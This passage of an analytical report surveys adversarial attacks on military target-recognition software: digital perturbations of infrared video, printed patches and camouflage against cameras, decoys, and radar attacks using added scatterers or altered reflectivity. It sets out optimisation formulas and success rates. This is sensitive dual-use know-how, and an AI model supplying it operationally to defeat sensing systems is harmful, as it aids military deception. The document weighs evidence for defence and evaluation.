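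TNO did not test this second break-in. The researchers added the pattern to recorded frames in software and describe no test with a live camera or data link. Insertion may be harder than they suggest. Their video is greyscale, but YOLOv3 expects three colour channels, so they copied each frame into all three and trained a three-channel pattern. A single-channel video stream could not carry a pattern that differs between channels. An attacker would have to add it after the copying, inside the recognition computer, or train a single-channel pattern, which might be less effective.

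Van Lier and colleagues call the white-box attack a worst case because it assumes that the system is fully compromised. This gives the attacker the most knowledge possible, but Chow and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker with the same knowledge could do more damage by computing a new perturbation for each frame.

### Would an intruder use it?

An enemy with this much access could attack in simpler ways. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), allied national research by RAND for the US Department of Defense, judges many attacks that hide objects impractical because they require too much knowledge and unrealistic means of delivery. It notes that an intruder who can alter sensor pixels inside a military network could also launch "more-destructive attacks", and therefore assumes that the enemy in its scenario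 would have to use physical attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise says that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones once the attacker has access.

An attacker might perturb the images rather than cut the video feed because a perturbation is harder to notice. A dead feed prompts a repair, but when the software misses a tank, its output looks the same as it would for an empty field. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder could subtly manipulate data while staying in the network. But an intruder who controls the recognition software could hide the tank just as well by deleting its box from the report. The perturbation has a clear advantage only when the attacker can reach the images but not the software that processes them.

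The better defence of TNO's test is that it can expose weaknesses that attackers with less access could also exploit. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They attacked a model that classified small everyday photographs with 73% accuracy. An attack using full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one using a substitute with a different design and different training data reduced it to 18%. Blurring the substitute's training images to imitate a different sensor weakened the attack by only two percentage points.

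TNO's patterns lost much more of their effect when transferred between cameras. The experiments differ in that one used a classifier and a new perturbation for each image, while the other used a detector and a universal pattern. Even so, TNO's result is more relevant to military sensors. It suggests that a white-box test may reveal little about what an attacker can do without imagery from the right kind of camera.

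*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. It adds that the Air Force cannot test for every potential cyber vulnerability. A commander may therefore want the model tested as well as the network around it, to learn what would happen if an intruder reached the video stream.

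### Later work on infrared, video and transfer

A search found no allied defence laboratory that repeated TNO's test in 2025 or 2026. The next volume in the conference series that published the TNO study, SPIE's *Artificial Intelligence for Security and Defence Applications III* (2025), lists papers on patches, poisoning and attack detection, but no title about universal perturbations of military video. TNO's paper in that volume, *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), deals with poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the images given to a trained model.

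Outside research has continued on each of the open questions. For infrared, *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) used iterated attacks on either the class or the position of objects, with TNO's limit of 8/255. The paper is mainly about a defence, and its data include a public set of thermal images rather than recordings of tanks at several kilometres.

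In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) computed a universal perturbation that concentrates its changes in the background. They penalised the perturbation's nuclear norm, which is low when a few simple structures can describe the whole pattern. An ATR defence that inspects only the pixels around a suspected vehicle could miss such an attack.

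Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that current attacks transfer poorly to detectors based on transformers, a network design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. YOLOv3 uses an older design that builds up its output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Because earlier attacks were weak against transformers, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) developed one specifically for them in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. An armed force that replaces YOLOv3 with a transformer may defeat patterns computed for the old detector, but it would still need to protect the new model's parameters.

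A search found no NATO publication that reports a digital perturbation test on camera or infrared target recognition. Alhajjar's essay only urges awareness of robustness before AI is used in critical applications. The missing IST-210 proceedings or a restricted report could contain such a test.

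## Patches, camouflage and decoys in front of cameras

A pattern on a vehicle's roof reaches the enemy's model through the enemy's own camera, so no one has to break into the system. TNO's digital attack set every pixel exactly, but a printed pattern appears in the image tilted, shrunken and faded, and may no longer work. Several allied laboratories have published experiments with such patterns, though most added the patterns to photographs by computer. Field tests of printed patterns have produced conflicting results about whether they work.

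### What the field does to a pattern

As the camera moves to one side, a flat patch's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to half at 60° and about a third at 70°, and the details of the pattern shrink with it.

A patch covers fewer pixels in both width and height as the camera moves farther away. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a South Korean study outside the NATO-sponsored research, Woo and Lee (2026) designed a patch on a grid of 200 by 160 pixels, printed it at 1,189 by 841 mm, put it on car roofs and filmed it from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Each pixel in the aerial photographs used to train their detector covers about 15 centimetres of ground, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).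 At that resolution the whole sheet would cover about eight pixels by six, and almost all of the design would be lost.

Light is hard to plan for when designing a patch. When Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, glare from the sun, dust thrown up by the wheels and trees partly hiding the vehicle changed the colours that the camera recorded from the patch. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and movement blurs fine detail.

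In allied national research, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) computed adversarial patterns for photographs of frigates. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the patterns withstood added noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. This is probably because random noise mostly cancels out across an image, whereas blur removes fine structure everywhere.

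### Optimising for the average view

Attackers try to prepare for these losses with a method called expectation over transformation. They compute the pattern for the average of many simulated views instead of for a single photograph. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, give a version for patches that move in three dimensions. In slightly simplified notation it is

q* = arg max_q E_(I,R,T) [ Φ(y′ | A(q, I, R, T)) ].

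Here q is the pattern and I is an image drawn from a large set. R and T are the patch's rotation and shift relative to the camera, drawn at random from the ranges the attacker expects. The function A warps the pattern to fit that view and inserts it into the image. Φ is the probability that the model gives to the false label y′, and E is the average over all the draws. An attacker who wants to hide an object instead minimises the average objectness score.

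No computer can try every view, so at each step the software samples a batch of images and views, calculates the gradient of the average result and adjusts the pattern. TNO used a simple form of this method when it flipped, shifted and resized its training frames.

Suppose a camera could see the patch from three directions. Pattern A succeeds 90% of the time from the front but only 10% from either side, an average of 37%. Pattern B succeeds 50% of the time from all three. The method selects B because its average is higher, even though A is much better from the front. An attacker who knows where the camera will be should therefore train on a narrow range of views.

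A pattern that performs well on average can also fail every time from a particular direction. Lennon and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised average performance and leave the worst case to later work.

Simulating more conditions during training does not necessarily make a patch more effective. Woo and Lee trained some patches with artificial snow, rain, fog and changes of light, and others without. They conclude that the weather effects did not improve the attack, because the patches trained with them reduced the detector's objectness scores by less. But the same patches reduced the detector's mAP by more in all six comparisons. On the roof, for example, mAP fell to 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without it. Whether the weather training helped therefore depends on the measure, and mAP is closer to what an operator would notice.

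### The Johns Hopkins experiments

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which works largely for the US government, presented its patch research in a paper for the STO symposium IST-190, which is a NATO publication. This report treats the underlying studies as allied national research because of APL's defence role, although *Patch Attack Invariance* names no sponsor. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) describe the purpose as a principled way to evaluate patch attacks and the factors that affect their success.

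According to the IST-190 paper, patch size mattered most, and training over wider rotations made a patch's success more consistent across angles but lower overall. The paper also reports a video study in which success fell to zero when the patch turned about 60° to either side.

Lennon and colleagues describe that last experiment differently. They used a computer to insert flat patches into still photographs at simulated angles. The attacker had full knowledge of the target, ResNet-50, a common network for classifying everyday photographs. Each patch had to make the network output one particular false label. The researchers chose 15 labels, of which five were easy for patches to produce, five were of medium difficulty and five were hard. They tested every patch at each angle on 320 photographs.

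The table gives the average success rate over a 180° range of yaw (sideways rotation). A score of 1 would mean the patches succeeded at every angle.

| False label | Trained facing the camera | Trained to ±20° | Trained to ±40° | Trained to ±60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Training over a wider range of angles raised the average score for the easy and medium labels, but the hard labels scored poorly regardless of the range. The choice of label affected the score more than the training range did. The best group scored not far below 0.67, which is what a patch would score if it worked perfectly out to ±60° and failed beyond that.

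Rotation in the plane of the image explains part of the disagreement with the IST-190 paper. Patches trained only in the upright position approached 100% success in that position for the easy and medium labels, but failed as soon as they were rotated. Patches trained at all rotation angles had a lower peak success rate but worked at most angles, and for the easy labels this raised the average over all angles from 0.08 to 0.81. Lennon and colleagues contrast this result with earlier APL work by Fendley and others.

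They also found that patches worked better when they looked larger in the image, even at distances included in the training. They suggest this is because a larger patch shows more detail, takes up more of the picture and is more likely to hide the real object. The last reason does not depend on the computed pattern, since a blank sheet would also hide the object.

### Does geometry set a limit?

The APL researchers infer that geometry fundamentally limits static patches. A patch looks narrower from the side, and optimising its pattern doesn't change that. Success dropped steeply near 60° of yaw whatever the training range, and was zero in almost every case by 70°.

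The experiment supports an angular limit for one flat patch, but the same limit probably does not apply to every patch and camera. At 60° the patch still appears half as wide as it does head-on, but it has lost detail. A larger patch or a sharper camera should restore some of that detail and extend the limit to wider angles. The yaw test could not show this because it kept the simulated distance fixed at 7 metres. It also required one specific false label, which may be harder to achieve than making a detector miss an object.

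*Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), a paper from outside NATO-sponsored research, studies patterns that alter an object's entire texture. These make viewing angle less of a problem, because a camera that loses sight of one patterned side of a vehicle may see another. According to the paper, existing techniques still struggle in variable physical environments, partly because a camera samples the texture more densely from close up than from far away, a problem that covering the whole vehicle does not solve.

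Under the APL limit, a patch on a roof would work only against cameras looking more than about 30° below the horizontal. That would include a camera on a drone overhead but not one on another vehicle. Viewing angle may therefore limit which enemy sensors static patches can affect without making the patches useless.

### Covering, matching the background and exploiting the model

A pattern can defeat recognition software without exploiting any weakness in it. A sheet across a car's roof hides features that the detector needs, and a camouflage net makes a vehicle resemble the ground. A computed pattern, by contrast, can leave most of the vehicle visible and still lower the detector's score, because its colours and shapes push the model's calculations towards the wrong answer. Replacing the model may defeat the computed pattern, but the sheet will still hide the features underneath it.

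Testing a random pattern of the same size in the same place helps show whether a patch works by covering the target or by exploiting the detector. Woo and Lee ran this test on aerial photographs, using a YOLOv3 detector and digitally inserted patches. The table gives the detector's mAP and includes only the computed patterns trained without weather effects.

| Position | No pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
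|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Two strips beside the car | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

They conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than covering or placement alone, mainly caused the drop. Their own mAP figures for the roof suggest the opposite. The random pattern lowered mAP by 36 percentage points and the optimised one by 50, so nearly three quarters of the drop was possible without any knowledge of the model. With two strips beside the car, the random pattern produced only a little over a third of the optimised pattern's drop. The objectness scores support their conclusion better, since the random roof pattern reduced them by 29% and the optimised one by 73%.

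The strips lie around the car without covering it, so occlusion cannot explain why random strips reduced detection so much. They may disrupt surroundings that the detector uses to recognize the car, such as a clear margin of road. Without random strips as a control, researchers would have attributed the whole loss to the attack.

Løkken and colleagues used stricter controls. Before trying their computed patterns, they filled the same areas of the frigates with a checkerboard and with pieces of cruise ships. Every classifier still confidently labelled the frigates as military. Covering part of the hull therefore could not explain the cases where a computed pattern changed the label.

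Camouflage traditionally aims to match the background. Karin Stein, an expert at the STO, told Defence and Security that camouflaged objects merge into their environment because their important signature parameters are similar to the background's. She added that most equipment in use is static and designed for visible light in one predetermined environment. Camouflage that matches the background can also work against software. In research not sponsored by NATO, Gulrez, Culpepper and Phung (2024) generated patterns that blend into the scene and applied them to a public set of street photographs, which reduced the YOLOv8 detector's mAP to 7.2%.

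A garish pattern could thus produce the same low score as one that blends into the background. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial patch would be most interesting if it outperformed existing cheap methods, including printed pictures of other objects or textures. An army deciding whether to replace its camouflage nets would need to make the same comparison.

### Patterns for people and software

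Researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute that works on camouflage assessment, began by studying the classifier rather than the camouflage pattern. *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition* (Schwegmann, 2022), which is allied national research, used two methods for explaining a network's decisions. LIME hides parts of an image and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network to mark the regions that contributed most to a label. If the marks fall on a tank's wheels and gun barrel, a camouflage designer knows to hide those parts.

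This approach could avoid some of the limits that APL found. A cover over the wheels works at any angle from which it still hides them, and the camera does not have to resolve a fine pattern. However, as Schwegmann notes, the features that matter most depend largely on the training data. A defender who retrains the model on different images could make it rely on the turret instead, and the cover's designer would probably not know.

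The institute has also worked on patterns that deceive both people and models. *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage for counter-AI reconnaissance* (Hübner and Schwegmann, 2023) starts from Dual Attribute Adversarial Camouflage, a technique that aims to evade both artificial intelligence and human observers. It adds the goal of confusing more than one network without making the pattern easier for people to see, and presents two approaches with first test results. *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance* (Schwegmann and Hübner, 2024) treats hidden features and dual-purpose patterns as parts of the same problem and discusses how robust the patterns are.

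The goal of fooling a model conflicts with the goal of hiding a vehicle from people. Strong colours and contrasts give an optimiser more patterns to choose from, but they attract the eye. A designer can limit the pattern to the greens and browns of ordinary netting, but this rules out many patterns that might have fooled the model. A conspicuous patch may also reveal a vehicle to other software. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, IQT, an American non-profit investor that serves the intelligence agencies, asked whether a program could search overhead images for the patches themselves.

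*A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025), which came partly from TNO and is therefore allied national research, found that a YOLO network's performance correlated with that of human observers. The two diverged at close range, where high-contrast elements that break up a vehicle's shape seemed to affect the network. Good conventional camouflage may therefore give some protection against software without being adapted for it, but its success with people does not prove it will work against a detector.

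A designer also rarely knows which network the enemy uses. FFI addressed this by training a pattern against several at once. Løkken and colleagues first built classifiers from photographs on a ship-spotting website, training some on 93,000 images of military and civilian vessels and others on 3,600 images of frigates and cruise ships. They then trained a generator network to alter a marked area in 500 frigate photographs until a fixed classifier classified the ships as civilian, which produced striped patterns.

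In a test on six photographs, the pattern easily fooled the classifier used to create it. To attack several networks, the researchers trained a generator against four classifiers of different depths and changed its goal from producing a confident "civilian" classification to pushing each network's confidence in "military" below 25%. They conclude that this can weaken a wider range of classifiers. The test set is far too small to show how much wider, and the researchers did not paint the pattern on a real ship.

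With the FFI pattern, a detector could still report a ship and get only the label wrong, because the pattern does not hide anything. That may be enough if the software is used to decide which vessels to let pass and which to raise an alarm about.

Other work also suggests that patches can transfer between models. *Network transferability of adversarial patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024), which is probably allied national research, tested many object detectors on two datasets and found that patches computed on larger models transferred better than those computed on smaller ones. *Vision transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025), allied national research from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, confirms that patches can transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The size of the pretraining dataset and the pretraining method strongly affected the transformers'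 resistance.

This result qualifies the finding by Winter and colleagues that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. The two studies did not test the same models and attacks, so both findings can be true. But an armed force should not rely on changing a detector's architecture to protect it against patches.

### The dispute over patches in the field

TNO's early work on patches was optimistic. *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020), an allied national study, looked at drone surveillance of large military assets such as aircraft, which are hard to hide under a net. The researchers varied the size, position, number and visual prominence of the patches, and found that a patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could hide all of it from a YOLO detector. They call such attacks a realistic alternative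 to traditional camouflage, but they inserted the patches by computer and did not photograph printed patches from the air.

Hartnett and colleagues, from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University, took that step and reached the opposite conclusion. Their work is probably allied national research, since it overlaps with the RAND study for the US Department of Defense by Zhang and colleagues. A drone filmed a Jeep on a desert property, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without patches in the scene. The team ran four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector on the 22 video sequences. One had been trained only on everyday photographs, and the others had further training on satellite, aircraft or drone images.

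The researchers computed patches against each of the four versions using expectation over transformation, varying rotation, scale, position and brightness. They ran all four versions on every image with a printed patch, which tested both white-box and black-box attacks. The physical attacks were "entirely ineffective", and the researchers suggest that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated.

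The authors say their tests were not comprehensive, and some of their evaluations were qualitative. None of the detectors was the best available or optimised for the test conditions, a choice they defend as typical of how people use such models. This meant the patches had to work despite two changes at once, from screen to print and from the training images to noticeably different conditions.

Woo and Lee's printed patches worked much better. The researchers filmed three cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres, and compared the cars' average objectness scores with and without a patch in the same scene. In the street filmed from the building, the roof patch reduced the score to between 20% and 34% of the original. In the car park filmed from the drone, it reduced the score to 21% in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun.

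The paper's abstract reports only the street results, which makes the roof patch look more dependable than it was. A patch can also lower a car's score without hiding the car. If a bare car scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a patch that leaves 30% of the score (0.27) hides the car, while one that leaves 75% (0.675) does not.

In simulation, the three strips around the car reduced the objectness score by 86%, more than the roof patch did. In two physical tests in sunlight, they reduced it by only 57% and 25%, and the roof patch did better, so relying on the simulation alone would have led to the wrong choice of layout.

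The results disagree less than the conclusions suggest. The South Korean cameras were at a half to a third of the height of the desert drone, and the patches were tested against the detector they had been computed for. Woo and Lee give no field result for a printed random pattern, so simply covering the target may account for much of their success. Their test shows that a printed patch can lower a detector's confidence at heights where small drones fly. The effect can disappear in harder conditions, as it did in the desert, but that test does not show whether height, light or the mismatch with the training images was responsible.

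Allied work on these questions continues. The proceedings *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025) include papers on generating patches for physical camouflage, on patch size and positioning, and on classifiers under atmospheric effects. Their titles do not show whether anyone carried out a field trial. Other allied trials from 2025 and 2026 have not been checked, nor have the publications of SCI-359, the NATO research task group on camouflage, concealment and deception against AI. The group's title is public, but no finding can be attributed to it here.

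### Beyond visible light

A patch printed for a daylight camera may do little in thermal infrared. It can still matter if it blocks heat, but that effect comes from covering the target, not from the printed pattern. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, a vendor's article, says camouflage can look effective to the eye and still stand out to software that uses thermal or radar data. It recommends designing and testing camouflage for several bands at once.

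The Royal Military Academy's *AI – Resistant Camouflage*, a defence-funded Belgian project, runs from 2023 to 2027 with a budget of €0.4 million. Its third phase is planned to extend the research to thermal imaging. In the United States, *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) responded to a request to a defence information centre for ways to defeat an adversary's EO/IR target recognition.

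The APL inference applies to static patches, so it might not hold for a surface that changes. TNO's *ACROSS* describes a European Defence Fund project in which TNO and 17 partners are developing adaptive camouflage for several parts of the spectrum. The stated aim is to make soldiers and equipment virtually invisible to enemy detection. Material that can change its appearance could in principle also display computed patterns, but this would require knowing where the enemy's camera is.

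### Decoys

Camouflage is meant to cause missed detections, and decoys are meant to cause false ones. Hartnett and colleagues apply this division to adversarial patches, calling a patch camouflage if it hides a vehicle and a decoy if it makes the detector report a vehicle where there is none. The digital counterpart of a decoy patch is the fabrication attack.

An ordinary decoy, such as an inflatable tank, has the shape and colours that the software has correctly learned to associate with a tank, so it does not need to exploit the model, and it may also deceive the operator. A computed decoy could be a flat sheet that looks like nothing in particular to a person but that the detector confidently labels a tank. It might be easier to carry, but an operator who looks at the video could dismiss it at once, and its effect depends on the model in a way that an inflatable's does not.

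Hiding a tank lets it go unnoticed, while a decoy that produces a false detection takes up the operator's attention and time and may waste a weapon. A false detection in a single frame may achieve little if the system waits for repeated detections, so a decoy, like a hiding patch, has to keep working as the camera's angle and distance change.

In the infrared, a convincing decoy must also have plausible hot and cold areas, because a printed picture of a tank would be roughly as warm as the ground around it. A decoy for several bands has to look right in each, since a system that compares daylight and thermal images could detect that the "tank" has no warm engine. Løkken and colleagues list decoys and flares among the existing countermeasures for naval vessels but assume that they can mask a ship only for a short time, which was one of their reasons for studying painted patterns.

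Judging by its title, NATO's exploratory team SCI-ET-064 studies multispectral decoys for land warfare, but it may not study their effect on recognition software. Its publications have not been checked for this report. The successful patch experiments measured lower scores for real vehicles or wrong labels for objects that were present, so they do not establish how often a physical decoy would make a military detector report a vehicle on empty ground.

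## Attacks on radar target recognition

A printed pattern designed to fool a camera has little effect on a radar, which measures how far away objects are and how strongly they reflect radio waves. To fool radar recognition software without breaking into it, an attacker has to change the echoes the radar receives. Researchers report high success rates from adding reflectors or altering vehicle surfaces, but only in simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues write in *SAIPAS* (2025, revised 2026) that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) system.

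### How echoes become an image

An aircraft with a SAR flies past or around a target, sends a pulse, records the echo, moves on a little and repeats. Each pulse sweeps through a band of frequencies. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, allied national research from Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, give the contribution of a single reflecting point to the recorded data. In slightly simplified notation it is

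E(f, p) = A · exp(−j4πfRₚ/c).

Here f is the frequency, p is the pulse number, A is the echo strength, Rₚ is the distance from the aircraft to the point at that pulse, c is the speed of light and j is the square root of −1. The exponential gives the phase, which goes through a full turn whenever the distance changes by half a wavelength, so it is very sensitive to small changes in distance.

Back-projection turns these samples into an image. For each pixel, the computer calculates how far that spot was from the aircraft at every pulse, removes the phase that this distance would have produced, and adds up the samples. The sum is large if a reflector stood there, because the samples' phases then match. Otherwise the phases vary and the samples mostly cancel.

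The smallest detail a radar image can resolve along the line of sight is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. Across the line of sight it is c/(4f₀ sin(φ/2)), where f₀ is the centre frequency and φ is the angle over which the aircraft collects echoes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a centre frequency of 9.6 GHz, a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz and an angle of 2.9° for a standard set of military images. The resolution is therefore about 25 centimetres along the line of sight and 31 centimetres across it, so a tank is only a couple of dozen resolution cells long.

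Most of those cells are dark. Unless flat armour faces the aircraft squarely, it reflects the pulse away from it. In a corner made of three plates at right angles, the pulse bounces off each plate and returns the way it came, over a wide range of incoming directions. A vehicle has a limited number of such corners, for example where a stowage box meets the hull, and these produce most of the bright points. The vehicle also blocks the pulse from the ground behind it, so that ground returns no echo and appears as a shadow whose outline depends on the vehicle's height and shape.

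As the aircraft moves around the vehicle, different corners come into view and the shadow swings. Interference changes the image even faster. Suppose two reflecting points are ten centimetres apart, side by side as seen from the aircraft. They lie in the same resolution cell, so the image shows only the sum of their echoes. At equal distances the echoes reinforce each other. At 9.6 GHz, they cancel if the distances differ by 0.78 centimetres (a quarter of a wavelength). Turning the vehicle by about 4.5° creates that difference. An optical patch, by contrast, shrinks only gradually as the viewing angle changes.

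People find synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images hard to read. Lemeire and colleagues argue that this makes SAR attractive to an attacker, because the user probably relies on software and the deception doesn't have to look natural to a person.

### Pixel perturbations

Changing one pixel in a SAR image has no simple physical equivalent, whereas changing a photograph's pixel by one grey level corresponds roughly to slightly lighter or darker paint at one spot. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAR-AE-SFP* that a SAR pixel's value is the accumulated energy of many echoes, and that methods borrowed from photography do not link the altered pixels to a radar signal. A real object added to the scene appears as a blurred point with fainter side lobes, in a pattern that depends on the radar. No object can brighten one pixel, darken the next and leave the rest unchanged, but a gradient-sign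 perturbation requires this kind of pixel-by-pixel control over the whole image.

Shadows add another restriction. Ye, Kannan and colleagues note in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) that an object placed in shadow returns so little signal that it would barely show in the image. Pixel perturbations are therefore mainly useful to an intruder who already has access to the data, and the doubts about access in TNO's infrared test apply here too.

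Goodwin and colleagues added the perturbation to the complex-valued samples before back-projection, so the image-forming step spread each change over many pixels, as it would for a real echo. They simulated 1,000 radar images of each of 715 objects in four simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders, and used the perturbed signals to train more robust classifiers. To reproduce these perturbations from outside the radar, an attacker would have to control every sample it received.

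*Adversarial ML Radar Literature* (Majumder, 2024) summarises allied national research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that tried two kinds of digital attack. The researchers perturbed the pixels of measured images of military vehicles. In a separate dataset of civilian vehicles, they perturbed the raw echo data before forming the images.

Peng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, tested how well pixel perturbations survive ordinary image processing. Their work is outside NATO-sponsored research. The table gives the average attack success rate over eight networks.

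| Pixel attack | No filter | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 42.4% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepFool | 96.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Speckle-variant attack | 80.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and simple smoothing removes nearly all of its effect. The speckle-variant attack, an earlier method from the same group, makes broader and smoother changes, and most of its effect remains after smoothing. Smoothing therefore works against very fine perturbations, but not against every digital attack on radar images.

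The figures for projected gradient descent also depend on a very tight limit on pixel changes, about 0.8 of a grey level. Within that limit, the attack fooled MobileNetV2, a compact general-purpose network, every time, but AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, only 2.3% of the time. In a separate test with a limit of four grey levels, AConvNet's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 41.9%.

### Added scatterers

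An attacker who cannot reach the data can put something reflective on or near the vehicle. Peng and colleagues restricted their main attack to changes that such an object could in principle produce. They used the attributed scattering centre model, which describes the echo of one scatterer as

E(f, φ) = A · (jf/f₀)^α · exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c) · sinc(2πfL sin(φ − φ₀)/c) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ).

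In this formula, φ is the viewing angle within the flight path. Seven quantities describe the scatterer: its strength A, its position x and y, its length L, its orientation φ₀, and α and γ, which describe how the echo varies with frequency and angle. The value of α depends on the scatterer's shape and is 1 for a three-plate corner and 0 for a sphere. For a compact object, L is zero and the fourth factor equals 1.

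The attack searches for the scatterers that raise the classifier's loss most:

max over Θ of L(θ, x + I(Θ), y), with at most N scatterers.

Θ holds the seven quantities for each scatterer, I(Θ) is the image the scatterers would produce, and x here is the original image. The software starts with 100 random sets of scatterers, placed on the vehicle or in its shadow. It follows the gradient for up to 90 steps of random size, sometimes accepting a step that makes the result worse to help it escape local optima. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle.

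The researchers tested 1,000 images that all eight networks had classified correctly. One scatterer changed the label in 53.7% of cases on average, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. With three scatterers, the success rate ranged from 74.8% for MobileNetV2 to 93.0% for AlexNet, an older general-purpose network. When they computed three scatterers against one network and tried them on another, the average success rate fell to 25.7%.

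Filtering weakened the scatterers much less than it weakened most pixel attacks. A median filter reduced the success rate of a single scatterer from 53.7% to 40.1%. Peng and colleagues describe their scatterers as more robust than the attacks others had studied, but their speckle-variant attack withstood both filters better.

The attack's success depended strongly on the position and brightness of the scatterers. In a smaller test, one scatterer succeeded 45.6% of the time when the search began on the vehicle or its shadow, and 20.9% when it began on the surrounding ground. Allowing the scatterer to be up to 1.5 decibels brighter than the vehicle's brightest point raised the success rate from 45.6% to 79.3%, probably in part because the software rescales every image by its brightest point, so a very bright scatterer darkens the whole vehicle. A defender might remove that part of the effect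 by changing the rescaling.

The simulation also simplifies how echoes combine. Peng and colleagues' formula adds brightness values, which contain no phase, so an added scatterer in their test can only make a pixel brighter. A real scatterer could also cancel part of the vehicle's own echo. They say that adding the images is equivalent to adding the signals, but this is true of complex samples, not brightness values.

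The attack may also be useful for defence. Training AConvNet on images with added scatterers raised its accuracy against attacks using three scatterers from 8.1% to 46.3%, whereas training on pixel perturbations raised it only to 10.9%.

### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

Many of the positions found this way would be useless in the field because they lie in the shadow. Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory addressed this problem with the On-Target Scatterer Attack. The Army laboratory also funded the work, so it is allied national research.

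They kept the same scattering model and added a score for position. Every pixel of the vehicle contributes a narrow bell-shaped curve to the score, and a cap makes all positions on the vehicle equally good. The attack then maximises

L(θ, x + I(Θ), y) + (λ/N) · Σᵢ S(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where S is the score of one scatterer's position and λ sets how much the score counts. While a scatterer is on the vehicle, the capped score has no slope and only the classifier's loss guides the search. If the scatterer drifts off, the slope pulls it back. The search stops when all the scatterers are on the vehicle and the classifier's confidence in the correct label is low, for example below 10%.

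Scatterers fixed to the vehicle also have the advantage of moving with it, whereas the shadow shifts whenever the radar's viewing direction changes.

Ye and colleagues tested one, two and three scatterers on 100 images, ten of each vehicle type, against nine classifiers. They report significantly higher success than the earlier attack, but show the rates only in a bar chart, without numerical values. The comparison also favoured their method, because they deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle before measuring success, and the earlier attack was not designed to keep its scatterers there. The test is better evidence that the Chinese figures depend on unrealistic positions than that the new search is stronger.

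The attack still assumes a stationary vehicle and a known viewing direction. It also uses a two-dimensional model, although the researchers plan to replace this with a three-dimensional one.

### Changing the vehicle's own reflections

Cui and colleagues left the number of objects alone and changed how strongly each part of the vehicle reflects. They work at Central South University in China, and their paper names no funder, so this is outside research. They used RaySAR, an open simulator that follows radar signals as they bounce around a three-dimensional model. The surface of each vehicle consists of thousands of small facets, and the attack moves each facet's reflectivity towards that of the ground:

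F′ = (1 − a) · F(vehicle) + a · F(ground).

The attack adjusts *a*, the share of ground reflectivity, for each facet. RaySAR provides no gradients, so the researchers changed the values slightly, simulated the image again and measured how much the loss rose. To save time, they adjusted a twentieth of the facets at once.

They also trained the classifiers on simulated images, and accuracy before the attack was 100%. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy after the attack and, as a control, after random changes to reflectivity. Each accuracy figure appears to be based on only 36 images, taken ten degrees apart.

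| Vehicle | Random changes | Computed changes |
|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 scout car | 100% | 0% |
| 2S1 howitzer | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 100% | 13.9% |
| T-72 tank | 100% | 16.7% |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle | 100% | 80.6% |
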